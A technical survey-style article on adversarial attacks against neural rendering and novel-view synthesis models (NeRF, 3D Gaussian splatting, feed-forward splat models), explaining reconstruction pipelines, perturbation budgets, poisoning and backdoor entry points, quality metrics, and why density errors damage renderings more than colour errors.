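# Adversarial robustness of neural rendering and novel-view synthesis models

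## How photographs become a renderable scene, and what an adversarial perturbation is

Novel-view synthesis produces an image of a scene from a camera position where no photograph was taken. Neural rendering models fit or predict a three-dimensional representation of the scene from ordinary photographs, then compute what a camera at the new position would record. Their adversarial robustness is how well they still render the scene when someone has deliberately altered the photographs, the camera positions, the training data or the model.

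Very small changes to the input photographs can ruin a rendering. In *NeRFool*, Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gave IBRNet, a model pretrained on many scenes, four photographs of a new scene and had it render another viewpoint. They then altered the photographs, moving no colour value by more than 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, and rendered the same viewpoint again. The alterations look like faint camera noise, if a person notices them at all. The second rendering had severe artifacts and a badly wrong depth map, and across eight real scenes the squared error rose about elevenfold. The attackers had full access to the model and targeted one viewpoint at a time.

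### From photographs to a pixel

Photographs do not come with exact camera positions, so most pipelines estimate them first. The standard method is structure-from-motion, which matches features across photographs to obtain each camera's pose (its position and orientation) and a sparse cloud of 3D points. *PoInit-of-View* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of this method and then attacks them. The software first finds keypoints, which are small distinctive patches such as corners, and summarises each as a list of numbers called a descriptor. It then pairs keypoints in different photographs when their descriptors are close and no other candidate's is nearly as close.

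Many of these pairs are wrong, so a geometric test filters them. If two cameras recorded the same fixed point at image positions x and x′ (each written with a 1 appended), then x′ᵀFx = 0, where F is a 3 × 3 matrix that encodes the cameras' relative position and orientation. RANSAC computes many candidate matrices, each from a few randomly chosen pairs, keeps the one that the most pairs satisfy, and discards the pairs that violate it. The remaining pairs determine the relative poses. Triangulation then places each matched point where its lines of sight cross. Finally, an optimization adjusts all cameras and points together to reduce the reprojection error, the distance between where a point appears in a photograph and where the current geometry projects it.

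All later steps depend on the camera poses and point cloud from structure-from-motion. *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan et al., 2020), which introduced the neural radiance field, took its poses for real photographs from COLMAP, a structure-from-motion package. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas et al., 2023), which introduced 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), also uses the point cloud to initialize the scene. Starting from random points instead more than tripled the squared error on three real scenes. The number of photographs also matters here. *Initialize to Generalize* (2025) varies the strength of the starting cloud by changing how many views go into structure-from-motion, on the expectation that more views give a fuller cloud.

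Once the camera poses are known, a NeRF stores the scene in a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density, which is how strongly that point blocks light. Mildenhall and colleagues let colour depend on viewing direction, so that a highlight can shift across a shiny surface as the camera moves, but made density depend on position alone. This restriction pushes the network toward multi-view consistency, where all images of the scene agree with one geometry.

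To render a pixel, the program sends a ray from the camera through that pixel, samples points along it, queries the network at each one and blends the answers from front to back. This is alpha compositing:

C = Σᵢ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ, with αᵢ = 1 − exp(−σᵢ δᵢ) and Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ⋯ (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here C is the colour of the pixel, and i counts the samples outward from the camera. Sample i has colour cᵢ and density σᵢ, and δᵢ is the distance from it to the next sample. The resulting opacity αᵢ is the share of light the sample stops, from 0 to 1. The transmittance Tᵢ is the share of light that gets through everything in front of sample i, so T₁ = 1.

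A ray might cross thin haze (α = 0.1), then a wall (α = 0.8), then a cupboard (α = 0.9). The haze gets a weight of 0.1, and the wall gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The cupboard is the most opaque of the three, but it gets only 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162 because little light reaches it. The pixel is mostly the colour of the wall.

Every operation in the equation is differentiable, so gradient descent can fit the network by comparing rendered pixels with photographed ones. An attacker can use the same gradients to find which change to an input would do the most harm.

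3DGS uses the same equation but represents the scene differently. Instead of a network, Kerbl and colleagues store a list of ellipsoids, called Gaussians. Each has a centre, a scale and rotation that fix its shape, an opacity, and a set of coefficients that let its colour vary with the viewing direction. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a single Gaussian that is green from the side and grey from overhead. To render an image, the program projects the Gaussians onto the image plane, sorts them by depth and blends them front to back. In the equation, i now counts the sorted Gaussians that overlap a pixel, and αᵢ is a Gaussian's learned opacity multiplied by the height of its projected bell curve at that pixel. 3DGS doesn't sample along rays, so it has no σᵢ or δᵢ.

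Training a 3DGS scene starts from the structure-from-motion points and repeatedly compares renderings with the photographs. Where the fit is poor, the average size of the positional gradient, which measures how strongly the optimization is moving a Gaussian, exceeds a threshold (0.0002 in the original settings). Every 100 iterations, the program clones the small Gaussians in these regions and splits the large ones in two, a step called densification. It also deletes any Gaussians that have become almost transparent. The photographs therefore determine the size of the model, and Kerbl and colleagues report 1 to 5 million Gaussians for their real scenes. *Poison-splat* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this dependence in an attack that increases the memory and time needed for training.

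### When the learning happens

The original forms of NeRF and 3DGS both use per-scene optimization, which means they learn each scene from scratch, using only its photographs, and the result works only for that scene. Optimizing a NeRF took Mildenhall and colleagues one to two days per scene on one graphics processor. With 3DGS, Kerbl and colleagues reduced the average to between 27 and 42 minutes, depending on the dataset.

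A generalizable NeRF is trained beforehand on many scenes. When it renders a new scene, its weights stay fixed and it takes the source views (the photographs supplied to it) as an additional input. As Fu and colleagues describe it, an encoder network turns each source view into a map of features. The program projects each point along a ray into every source view, looks up the feature at that location, and passes these features to the NeRF network, which returns density and colour. The rendering equation is unchanged. The three models in their experiments, IBRNet, MVSNeRF and GNT, all work this way. Users can still fine-tune such a model on the new scene, so the distinction between generalizable models and per-scene optimization is not perfectly sharp.

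Feed-forward models predict the whole scene in one pass. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gaussian versions as a function that maps N photographs of H × W pixels to H × W × N Gaussians, one for each input pixel. Two photographs of 256 × 256 pixels therefore give 131,072 Gaussians. Some of these models, such as pixelSplat and MVSplat, require camera poses alongside the photographs. Others, such as NoPoSplat and AnySplat, do not, so they need no structure-from-motion step. A related group of models predicts geometry and leaves rendering to other software. One of these is VGGT, a large transformer that returns camera poses, a depth map for each photograph and a point cloud in a single pass. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on VGGT.

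A generalizable NeRF goes back to the source views for every point it renders, and IBRNet and GNT by default pick the source views nearest to the requested camera. A feed-forward Gaussian model uses the photographs only once, to produce the Gaussians. It then renders every view from those Gaussians, so any error in them is present for every camera pointed at them.

For an attacker, the bigger division is between per-scene optimization and everything else. A pretrained model takes the photograph as input and its weights are fixed, so one gradient computation leads from the rendered pixel back to the photograph. A per-scene method trains on the photograph, so changing it alters an optimization that runs for thousands of steps, and the attacker has to anticipate the result. Lu and colleagues write this as one optimization nested inside another and say that solving it exactly is often infeasible.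 They approximate the solution by training their own stand-in scene and updating it as they go.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input, computed to make a model fail and kept small so that people will not notice it. Its size is usually limited by a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single colour value (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε). A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to about 3% of its range. The budget does not limit how many values change, and most attacks change nearly all of them.

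Within the budget the attacker looks for the δ that makes some loss as large as possible. The workhorse method is PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeats one update:

Iₜ₊₁ = Π(Iₜ + η · sign(∇L))

Iₜ is the altered photograph after t steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels, η is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. The step is added, despite the method's name, because the attacker wants to increase the loss. Wang and colleagues, for example, take 15 steps of 2/255 under a budget of 16/255. Fifteen steps in one direction would change a colour value by 30/255, but Π limits the change to 16/255. Fu and colleagues use a close variant, 500 iterations of the Adam optimizer with similar clipping.

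An attack on a rendered scene needs a different loss from an attack on an image classifier, because a scene has no correct label to push the output away from. Often there is no photograph at the target view either, since the model is meant to render views that were never photographed. Fu and colleagues therefore render the target view from the clean photographs first, then maximize the difference from that rendering. Song and colleagues attack a model that outputs geometry, and they train their attack to shrink the predicted point cloud toward the origin.

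Computing ∇L exactly requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has them is making a white-box attack. A black-box attacker sees at most the outputs, and must either estimate the gradient or compute it on a substitute model. In one of their two black-box methods, Qiao and colleagues estimate it by querying the model with a small random pattern added to the photographs, then again with the same pattern subtracted, and averaging over many patterns to learn which directions raise the loss. Wang and colleagues use a substitute, a differentiable 3DGS model of their own, to compute the gradient, and then run the altered photographs through an unmodified structure-from-motion program.

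Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model or scene fitted to it misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), which covers neural networks in general, describes how attackers can plant a backdoor by compromising the training pipeline or corrupting the weights directly, then upload the model to public repositories for others to download.

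In neural rendering, the form of the trigger depends on the model family. The user of a finished 3DGS scene supplies only a camera position, so the trigger has to be a viewpoint. A feed-forward model takes photographs as input, and *GhostSplat* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a faint fixed pattern added to them as the trigger. Its backdoor is "a conditional rule encoded in released weights". Ordinary photographs reconstruct normally, but photographs carrying the pattern produce a scene containing the attacker's content, even when the attacker never had that scene.

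### Reading the quality scores

Most results in this field come as PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. PSNR is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, turned round so that higher is better. For colours between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared error), and so root-mean-square error = 10^(−PSNR/20).

In the opening case, IBRNet averaged 23.73 dB over the eight scenes with clean photographs, a root-mean-square error of about 0.065. With altered photographs it averaged 13.30 dB, an error of about 0.216, so the squared error rose about elevenfold. On the 0 to 255 scale, the typical error went from roughly 17 steps to 55, although the alteration moved no input value by more than 8. These conversions describe a typical scene rather than the exact mean error, because the decibels were averaged over scenes. Even if every colour value had moved by the full 8 steps, the altered photographs would score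 30.1 dB against the originals, which is closer than IBRNet's clean renderings came to the ground truth.

SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images; in the same experiment it fell from 0.77 to 0.53. LPIPS measures the distance between two images in the feature space of a pretrained network and equals 0 for identical images; it rose from 0.24 to 0.45. All three scores worsened here, but they need not agree. Gao and colleagues found that a hard-edged checkerboard scores well on PSNR despite being plainly visible, and chose LPIPS as their main measure of how well a trigger is hidden.

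Absolute scores are hard to compare between experiments. Even without an attack, Mildenhall and colleagues' original NeRF scored 31.01 dB on synthetic objects and 26.50 dB on handheld photographs, so an attack's effect is better measured by the drop from the model's own clean score.

### Where an attacker can get in

How realistic an attack is depends mostly on what the attacker has to control. Altering photographs is the easy case, because the people building a scene often use images they didn't take. Fu and colleagues point out that source views of a tourist attraction, for example, often come from the internet or a third party, and Lu and colleagues name commercial services that build 3D scenes from whatever their users upload. These arguments suggest that an attack is feasible, but they don't document an actual one.

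An attacker who controls one stage can also corrupt a later stage without direct access to it. In Wang and colleagues' attack, the adversary only uploads photographs and sees the output, but the attack corrupts the camera poses and the starting points. Lu and colleagues' attack also does not modify the camera pose files.

Attacks on weights require much more. In Gao and colleagues' attack, the attacker needs a public model to start from, data and computing power to fine-tune it, and a victim who downloads the republished version. The attacker also needs access to the victim's own images to add the trigger, which makes the attack considerably harder to carry out than the phrase "poisoned download" suggests.

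Finished 3DGS scenes can be edited directly because they are plain lists of Gaussians. Hull and colleagues present two attacks, CLOAK, which needs only the training images, and DAGGER, which edits the finished scene without them. DAGGER requires the scene file and white-box access to the object detector that will process the renderings. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) does not need white-box access, and fine-tunes publicly available scenes without the original photographs or any knowledge of the detector's architecture.

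| Entry point | What the attacker must control | Families exposed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source photographs | The images a pretrained model receives for a new scene, plus its weights (white-box) or the ability to query it (black-box) | Generalizable NeRFs; feed-forward models | Fu and colleagues; Qiao and colleagues; Song and colleagues |
| Poses and starting points | Some of the photographs that go into structure-from-motion; no access to the pose files or the later model | Per-scene optimization; pretrained models that take their poses from structure-from-motion | Wang and colleagues |
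| Training images | The photographs used to fit one scene; the poses can stay as they are | Per-scene optimization | Lu and colleagues; Hull and colleagues (CLOAK) |
| Model weights | A checkpoint that victims download and, for an input trigger, the images they feed it | Pretrained models; shown on feed-forward Gaussian models | Gao and colleagues |
| Finished scene file | The stored Gaussians; for some attacks also the weights of the detector that views the renderings | Any scene stored as Gaussians | Hull and colleagues (DAGGER); *ComplicitSplat* |

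## Why results from image classifiers do not carry over directly

Most research on adversarial perturbations concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes one image, scores each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues write this in *NeRFail* (2024) as φ(I) = argmaxₖ f(I)ₖ, where f(I)ₖ is the score of class k for image I. An untargeted attack succeeds if φ returns any wrong class, and a targeted attack succeeds if it returns the class the attacker chose.

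Fu and colleagues gave three reasons why research on image classifiers does not settle how generalizable NeRFs behave under attack. The attacker changes two-dimensional photographs but has to corrupt a three-dimensional scene. Rendering uses operations that a classifier lacks, such as projecting points into photographs and compositing colours along a ray. The photographs are also not independent inputs, because they show the same geometry. Per-scene optimization and Gaussian splatting add further differences.

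Many attacks that involve a renderer still target classifiers. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) uses a NeRF to find camera positions from which a classifier mislabels an object, and NeRFail alters photographs so that a classifier mislabels the renderings. Success in both is measured by the classifier's errors, so a high success rate does not mean that the rendering is damaged. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues) surveys 24 attacks that use differentiable rendering and sorts them by five goals, from misclassification to wrong depth estimates. All five goals are failures of a downstream model rather than corrupted renderings.

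### Errors of degree

A classifier's answer is right or wrong, so an attack on it has a success rate. A rendering always contains some error, even from clean photographs, so the evaluator has to decide how much of an increase in error matters and which score to trust. When Qiao and colleagues doubled the attack budget from 8/255 to 16/255 on one scene, PSNR rose from 4.38 to 7.20 dB even though the renderings had not recovered. They had gone from black blotches to almost blank white, which scored higher because the real scene contained many near-white pixels.

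Some black-box attacks on classifiers start from a misclassified image and move it towards the original, staying just beyond the boundary where the label changes. Qiao and colleagues argue, without testing it, that these attacks cannot be used on feed-forward Gaussian models because there is no such boundary. An attacker could create one by counting every rendering with a PSNR below, say, 15 dB as a failure. But that requires computing the PSNR, which is more useful for guiding a search than a pass or fail derived from it.

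Targeted attacks also need a different kind of target from those used against classifiers. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Generalizable Neural Radiance Fields*, Horváth and Józsa (2023) made the models produce a predefined scene. A scene is a far more detailed target than a class label, since even one 400 × 300 rendering has 360,000 colour values.

### One changed pixel and two cameras

An example shows how geometry links the photographs. Camera A is at the origin and camera B is one metre to its right, and both face along the Z axis. Both have a focal length of 500 pixels and take images 640 pixels wide and 480 high. A point at (X, Y, Z), measured from the camera in metres, therefore appears in column 320 + 500·X/Z and row 240 + 500·Y/Z.

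The point P = (0.5, 0, 5) lies on a wall five metres away and appears in column 370 of photograph A. Measured from B, its X coordinate is −0.5, so it appears in column 270 of photograph B. Both pixels are in row 240. The user requests a view from halfway between the cameras, at (0.5, 0, 0), where P appears in column 320. When a generalizable NeRF renders that pixel, the sample at a depth of five metres takes its features from column 370 of A and column 270 of B.

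Suppose the attacker changes the pixel in column 370, row 240 of photograph A. Every point of the form (0.1·Z, 0, Z) projects to that pixel, and the target camera sees these points in different columns. If the renderer samples depths from 2 to 10 metres, the range is:

| Point | Where it lies | Column in A | Column in B | Column in the target view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0, 2) | In front of the wall | 370 | 120 | 245 |
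| (0.5, 0, 5) | On the wall | 370 | 270 | 320 |
| (1, 0, 10) | Behind the wall | 370 | 320 | 345 |

One changed pixel can therefore affect about 100 rendered pixels, in columns 245 to 345 of one row, along what computer vision researchers call an epipolar line. The affected area is actually several rows high, because the encoder computes each feature from a patch of the photograph.

Most of those 100 pixels will not visibly change if the model's geometry stays correct. The compositing equation weights each sample's colour by Tα. The opacity α is close to zero in front of the wall, and the transmittance T is close to zero behind it. A wrong colour in either place therefore has almost no effect on the rendered pixel, and the change is visible only around column 320. To affect the other rays, the perturbation must also change density, for instance by making the network place something solid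 at (0.2, 0, 2).

Photograph B makes that harder. For the point (0.2, 0, 2), the network also reads column 120 of B. If that pixel is unchanged, the two photographs don't match at the point, and a mismatch between views is normally evidence that no surface is there. To create a convincing false object, an attacker must make matching changes in column 370 of A and column 120 of B. A white-box attacker doesn't have to work out these pairs by hand, because the gradient passes through the projection and reaches both photographs at once.

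### The camera position comes later

Someone attacking a classifier knows the whole input, but someone attacking a renderer may control every photograph and still not know where the user will put the camera. This can make attacks on generalizable NeRFs much less effective. When Fu and colleagues altered photographs to ruin one viewpoint, the attack had almost no effect on other viewpoints, where IBRNet scored 23.36 dB, compared with 23.73 dB on clean photographs.

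That result qualifies their argument about shared geometry. If the attack had corrupted one scene that every camera saw, the damage should have spread to other viewpoints. It probably stayed mostly with one viewpoint because a generalizable NeRF goes back to the source views for every ray instead of storing a finished scene, so a perturbation can corrupt one camera's rays and leave the rest nearly intact. Fu and colleagues also sample many target views during the attack, which makes the perturbation less dependent on any one of them.

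Dong and colleagues handle an uncertain camera in a similar way, although their victim is a classifier. They first fit a NeRF to an object and freeze it. They then look for a probability distribution p(v) over camera positions that maximizes

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ·H(p)

where v holds three rotation angles and three shifts of the camera, R(v) is the rendering from v, L is the loss of classifier f on the true class y, E is the average over p, and H is the entropy of p, a measure of how spread out it is. Without the entropy term, the distribution would shrink to the single worst viewpoint, and nobody can position a real camera that precisely.

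*ViewFool* tested adversarial viewpoints on 100 synthetic objects, with ResNet-50 as one of two classifiers. ResNet-50 labelled 80.72% of ordinary views correctly, but renderings from the distribution of viewpoints that ViewFool found fooled it 88.79% of the time. Random search over the same range of positions fooled it 53.98% of the time, so unusual viewpoints explain much of the effect even without optimization. Images of the original 3D models from the most adversarial viewpoint found also fooled the classifier in 91% of cases, so the failures were not artifacts of the NeRF. The later *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), which trains classifiers to withstand such viewpoints, criticizes ViewFool for finding too little variety among them.

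ViewFool also shows how much memory it takes to differentiate through a renderer. Rendering one 400 × 400 image with 128 samples per ray requires about 20 million evaluations of the NeRF. Computing the gradient through all of them would take more than 300 GB of graphics memory, so Dong and colleagues estimate it from repeated renderings instead. They have to render complete images because a classifier can't score part of one. An attack on the renderer itself needs less memory. Its loss is a sum over pixels, so the attacker can use a small random set of rays at each step, as Fu and colleagues do.

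### When the photographs are the training data

Per-scene optimization trains a new model on photographs of each scene, so there is no pretrained model to attack, and altering the photographs is data poisoning. *IPA-NeRF*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, calls its attack on such models an "illusory poisoning attack".

Ordinary perturbations do badly as poison because the fitting process averages them. Take a point on a matte surface with true colour c₀ that appears in n photographs, and let the attacker shift its colour by δₖ in photograph k. The fitted colour c minimizes Σₖ(c − c₀ − δₖ)², and the solution is

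c = c₀ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + ⋯ + δₙ)/n

An attack computed separately for each photograph does not necessarily shift a scene point's colour in the same direction each time. If each shift is +8 or −8 steps at random and 25 photographs show the point, the average shift is typically 8/√25 = 1.6 steps. If all the shifts are in the same direction, the average is 8 steps. Real NeRFs do not fully average the shifts, because the colour they give a point can vary with viewing direction and so reproduce some of the differences between photographs.

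The NeRFail experiments also found that perturbations lost most of their effect after a NeRF was trained on the altered photographs. Jiang and colleagues first applied IGSM, a close relative of PGD, to each photograph separately. The altered photographs fooled the classifier Inception v3 59.3% of the time, but renderings from a new NeRF trained on altered photographs fooled it only 0.4% of the time. For a universal perturbation, which adds one fixed pattern to every image, the rate fell from 46.8% to 2.9%. Because the object's position in the frame changes between photographs, the fixed pattern still alters each surface point differently from one photograph to the next.

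NeRFail attaches the perturbation to the object. For every pixel in a few chosen views (three by default), it records the position in space of the sample that contributes most along the ray. Each recorded point gets its own colour shift. In any other photograph, a pixel takes a weighted average of the shifts at the nearest recorded points, so different photographs of the same surface receive matching changes. The simpler of two versions, NeRFail-S, builds up these shifts through repeated gradient steps. It fooled Inception v3 on 72.6% of the altered images and 66.5% of the new NeRF's renderings.

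An attack needs a larger perturbation budget when its effect must be consistent across views. On a toy Lego model with a budget of 8/255, IGSM fooled the classifier on 84.5% of the images it altered directly, while NeRFail-S succeeded on 2.0% of the renderings. NeRFail-S reached 41.0% at 16/255 and 100% at 32/255, a much more visible change. These tests used synthetic objects and attacked a classifier, and the method aims to keep the renderings close to the originals. They therefore measure which perturbations survive the fitting of a NeRF, not how much an attacker could degrade the rendered image.

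### Steps without a gradient and a variable amount of work

PGD needs a gradient from the loss back to the input, and some steps of scene reconstruction don't provide one. Densification in 3DGS, for example, turns a Gaussian into two when its average positional gradient passes a threshold of 0.0002. The number of Gaussians jumps at the threshold and is constant on either side, so an attacker can't use its derivative to decide how to change the input. Structure-from-motion has similar steps, since it either accepts or rejects each pair of keypoints. An attacker has to replace these steps with a smooth approximation or find another quantity that predicts their outcome.

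A standard image classifier performs the same number of operations on every image of a given size, so a perturbation can change its answer but not its running time. With densification, the amount of computation depends on the photographs, so an attack such as Lu and colleagues' can do harm by increasing this computation, even if the finished rendering looks good. Feed-forward models that output one Gaussian per input pixel are not exposed to this kind of attack, because the size of the photographs fixes the number of Gaussians.

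### Guarantees about a label

Some defences for classifiers come with a proof, usually that φ(I + δ) = φ(I) for every perturbation δ within a stated budget, where φ(I) is the top class for image I. The class scores can change as long as the top class stays the same. If an attack lowers the correct class's score from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises the runner-up's to 0.4, the guarantee still holds.

A proof that a classifier's top class will not change does not limit how far its individual outputs can move. A rendered image has no top class, and the size of each change matters. If a colour value falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the pixel is wrong by about 76 steps out of 255. A useful guarantee for a renderer would have to limit how far each colour value can move, for every camera position the user might choose.

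### How much of the toolkit does transfer

Even so, results on pretrained models suggest that rendering models do not need an entirely new theory of attacks. An attack can optimize through an encoder and a differentiable renderer as it would through a longer network. Qiao and colleagues ran standard PGD on the feed-forward model DepthSplat, replaced the classification loss with an image-quality loss, and cut its PSNR from 21.09 to 6.82 dB with a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps. Their query-based gradient estimate also comes from research on classifiers. Horváth and Józsa found that adversarial patches, also used against classifiers, work on generalizable NeRFs. Defences also transfer to some extent. Fu and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs, makes generalizable NeRFs more robust.

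Meng, Manicke and colleagues (2025) defend the opposite position in *Advancing Adversarial Robustness in GNeRFs*. They attack generalizable NeRFs under an L2 budget, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes instead of the largest single change. They say their method differs from PGD because it perturbs rays as well as pixels, combines eight loss terms covering colour and density, and stores the perturbation as a separate variable. The loss is a real difference, but the other two are smaller than they sound. The algorithm still returns one perturbation for each source photograph, with the rays entering through the loss, and updating δ separately is equivalent to updating I + δ when the image I is fixed. The method is still recognizably a gradient attack with a loss designed for rendering.

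Perturbations computed on a substitute image classifier often work on the real target, but they transferred much less effectively between the three feed-forward Gaussian models that Qiao and colleagues tested. For DepthSplat, one of the three, perturbations computed on the other two models reduced PSNR only to 20.32 and 20.10 dB.

How well a classifier method transfers therefore depends largely on whether the target is a pretrained model or a scene fitted from scratch.

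| Classifier method | What happens with rendering models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Carries over to pretrained models with a new loss | Gradients flow from the rendered pixels back to the photographs |
| Gradient estimates from queries | Carry over to pretrained models | The attacker only needs to compute a loss from the output |
| Adversarial training | Carries over to generalizable NeRFs | They have a training stage before they see the user's scene |
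| Success rate | Needs changing | Error is a matter of degree, and the quality scores can disagree |
| Targeted attack | Needs changing | The target is an image or a scene instead of a label |
| Perturbation for one known input | Needs changing | The user picks the camera later, so the attack has to cover many views |
| Perturbing each photograph separately | Mostly fails against per-scene NeRFs | Fitting averages out changes that disagree between views |
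| Transfer from a substitute model | Mostly fails between the feed-forward Gaussian models tested | The models extract very different features |
| Boundary search | Fails unless the attacker adds a pass-or-fail threshold | The output has no label |
| Guarantee for the top label | Fails | It places no limit on errors in pixel colours |

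## Why errors in density do more damage than errors in colour

A NeRF returns a colour and a density for each point, and altered source photographs can corrupt both. Fu and colleagues found that density errors caused most of the damage in IBRNet, while density and colour errors did similar harm in MVSNeRF. This result depends partly on the compositing equation and partly on how each model predicts colour.

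### How far one error can move a pixel

Let wᵢ = Tᵢαᵢ be the weight of sample i, so that C = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ. The colour of sample k appears in only one term of this sum, so

∂C/∂cₖ = wₖ

The weights are never negative and add up to at most 1, so if an attack changes every colour along the ray, the pixel changes by no more than the largest of those changes. For example, if every colour is wrong by at most 0.05, the pixel is wrong by at most 0.05.

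Density has two effects. Raising σₖ makes sample k more opaque, and it also reduces the light that gets through to every sample behind k. Differentiating both effects gives

∂C/∂σₖ = δₖ (Tₖ₊₁cₖ − Σ wᵢcᵢ), with the sum over the samples behind k

The first term is the colour that sample k gains, and the second is the colour that everything behind it loses. Let Bₖ be the colour the pixel would have if the ray started just behind sample k. The sum then equals Tₖ₊₁Bₖ, and the derivative becomes

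∂C/∂σₖ = δₖ Tₖ₊₁ (cₖ − Bₖ)

A density error changes the image only if the sample differs in colour from what lies behind it. A white cup in front of a white wall could lose all its density and the image would look the same.

The same relation holds for the opacity of a Gaussian. *UGOD* (2026), a method for fitting 3DGS scenes to a few photographs, derives it as ∂C/∂αₖ = Tₖ(cₖ − Bₖ). *Exploration Matters for Escaping the Blur Trap in 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) adds that this derivative can't exceed Tₖ in size, because the colours cₖ and Bₖ both lie between 0 and 1.

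Density errors are limited too, because they only change the proportions in which the ray's colours are mixed. They can't produce a colour outside the range already present along the ray and in the background, but that range is often wide. For example, a ray can pass a dark chair and end at a bright window.

### A dark surface in front of a bright wall

Suppose a ray meets a dark surface two metres from the camera and an opaque wall at five metres. The surface has colour 0.1 and a density times spacing (σδ) of 3, and the wall has colour 0.9. The surface's opacity is 1 − e⁻³ = 0.95, so the pixel's colour is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14. The ray also passes through a sample of empty space one metre from the camera. The network returns a colour for that point, say 0.5, but its density is zero.

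The table shows what happens when one value changes. Rendered depth is the weighted average Σwᵢtᵢ, where tᵢ is the distance to sample i.

| Change | Pixel | Shift in pixel | Rendered depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | – | 2.1 m |
| Surface colour from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.095 | 2.1 m |
| Surface σδ from 3 to 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 4.2 m |
| Colour of the empty sample from 0.5 to 1 | 0.14 | 0 | 2.1 m |
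| σδ of the empty sample from 0 to 1 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 1.4 m |

Reducing the density of the dark surface lets the camera see the wall behind it, so the pixel goes from nearly black to fairly bright. Adding density to empty space puts a grey haze in front of everything. Unlike colour errors, both changes also corrupt the depth map, which matters if a robot uses it to avoid obstacles.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the surface loses nine tenths of its density while its colour changes by only 0.1. A colour error could do equal damage if it raised the surface from 0.1 to 0.68. For very small errors, the pixel is more sensitive to the surface's colour than to its density. It changes by 0.95 per unit of colour but by only 0.04 per unit of σδ, because just 5% of the light initially passes through the surface. As the surface thins, the pixel's sensitivity to σδ rises to 0.59, so a linear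 estimate from the starting point would give a shift of 0.11 instead of 0.55.

Nothing blocks the empty sample, so the pixel initially changes by 0.36 per unit of σδ added there, nine times as much as for the surface. A gradient attack on a scene like this one would at first change the image more by creating false objects in empty space than by making real ones transparent.

The algebra therefore shows that density errors can be very damaging, but not that an attack will produce them. Whether an attack does so depends on how much a perturbation of 8/255 in the photographs changes the network's density and colour outputs.

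### Swapping clean and attacked values

Fu and colleagues compared the effects of density and colour errors in IBRNet and MVSNeRF, using the eight real scenes of the LLFF dataset. They ran each model on clean photographs and again after their 8/255 attack on a single view. They then rendered that view twice, once with the attacked densities and clean colours, and once with the clean densities and attacked colours.

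One entry in their results looks like a misprint. For the scene "leaves", IBRNet scores 23.15 dB with attacked colours but only 18.93 dB with no attack, and the entry beside it, for the scene "horns", is also 23.15 dB. The table below therefore also gives IBRNet's averages without "leaves".

| Densities | Colours | IBRNet, eight scenes | IBRNet without "leaves" | MVSNeRF, eight scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
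| Clean | Clean | 23.73 dB | 24.41 dB | 23.24 dB |
| Attacked | Clean | 15.62 dB | 15.63 dB | 16.96 dB |
| Clean | Attacked | – | 23.12 dB | 17.50 dB |
| Attacked | Attacked | 13.30 dB | 13.11 dB | 16.58 dB |

On the seven usable scenes, attacked colours lowered IBRNet's PSNR by 1.3 dB, which corresponds to about a third more squared error. Attacked densities lowered it by 8.8 dB, or about 7.5 times the squared error. The renderings with attacked densities had their worst artifacts where the depth map was least realistic, as one would expect if camera rays were passing through real surfaces or hitting false ones.

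Attacking density and colour together caused a loss of 11.3 dB, more than the sum of the losses from attacking each alone. A likely reason is that wrong colours in empty space don't affect the image while the density there stays at zero. When the density is wrong too, those colours become visible.

Each perturbation in the swap was computed to maximize the total error, so the result shows only how one attack divided its damage between density and colour. An attack designed to corrupt only the colours might cause a loss of more than 1.3 dB, but Fu and colleagues did not try one.

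### Why MVSNeRF differs

Attacking colours lowered MVSNeRF's score by 5.7 dB, almost as much as the 6.3 dB drop from attacking densities. Fu and colleagues report an average difference of 0.62 dB, though their scores for the individual scenes give 0.54 dB. Most of that difference comes from one indoor scene, "room", where attacking density did 3.9 dB more damage than attacking colour. Without "room", the average difference falls to 0.06 dB. Attacking colour did more damage in four of the eight scenes.

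Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference between the models comes from how they predict colour. MVSNeRF's network outputs the colour of a point directly, so a corrupted feature can produce any colour. IBRNet projects the point into each source photograph, reads the pixels there and blends them, and its network predicts only the blending weights.

Suppose a point on a wall has values of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 in four photographs, and the attacker can shift each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The blended colour must then lie between 0.46 and 0.54, whatever weights the corrupted network assigns to the photographs. The range is much wider when the photographs disagree, for instance at a point in empty space that lines up with a chair in one photograph and a window in another. But clean densities give such a point almost no weight in the rendered pixel, so IBRNet's small loss from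 attacked colours was measured under the conditions that most limit the damage.

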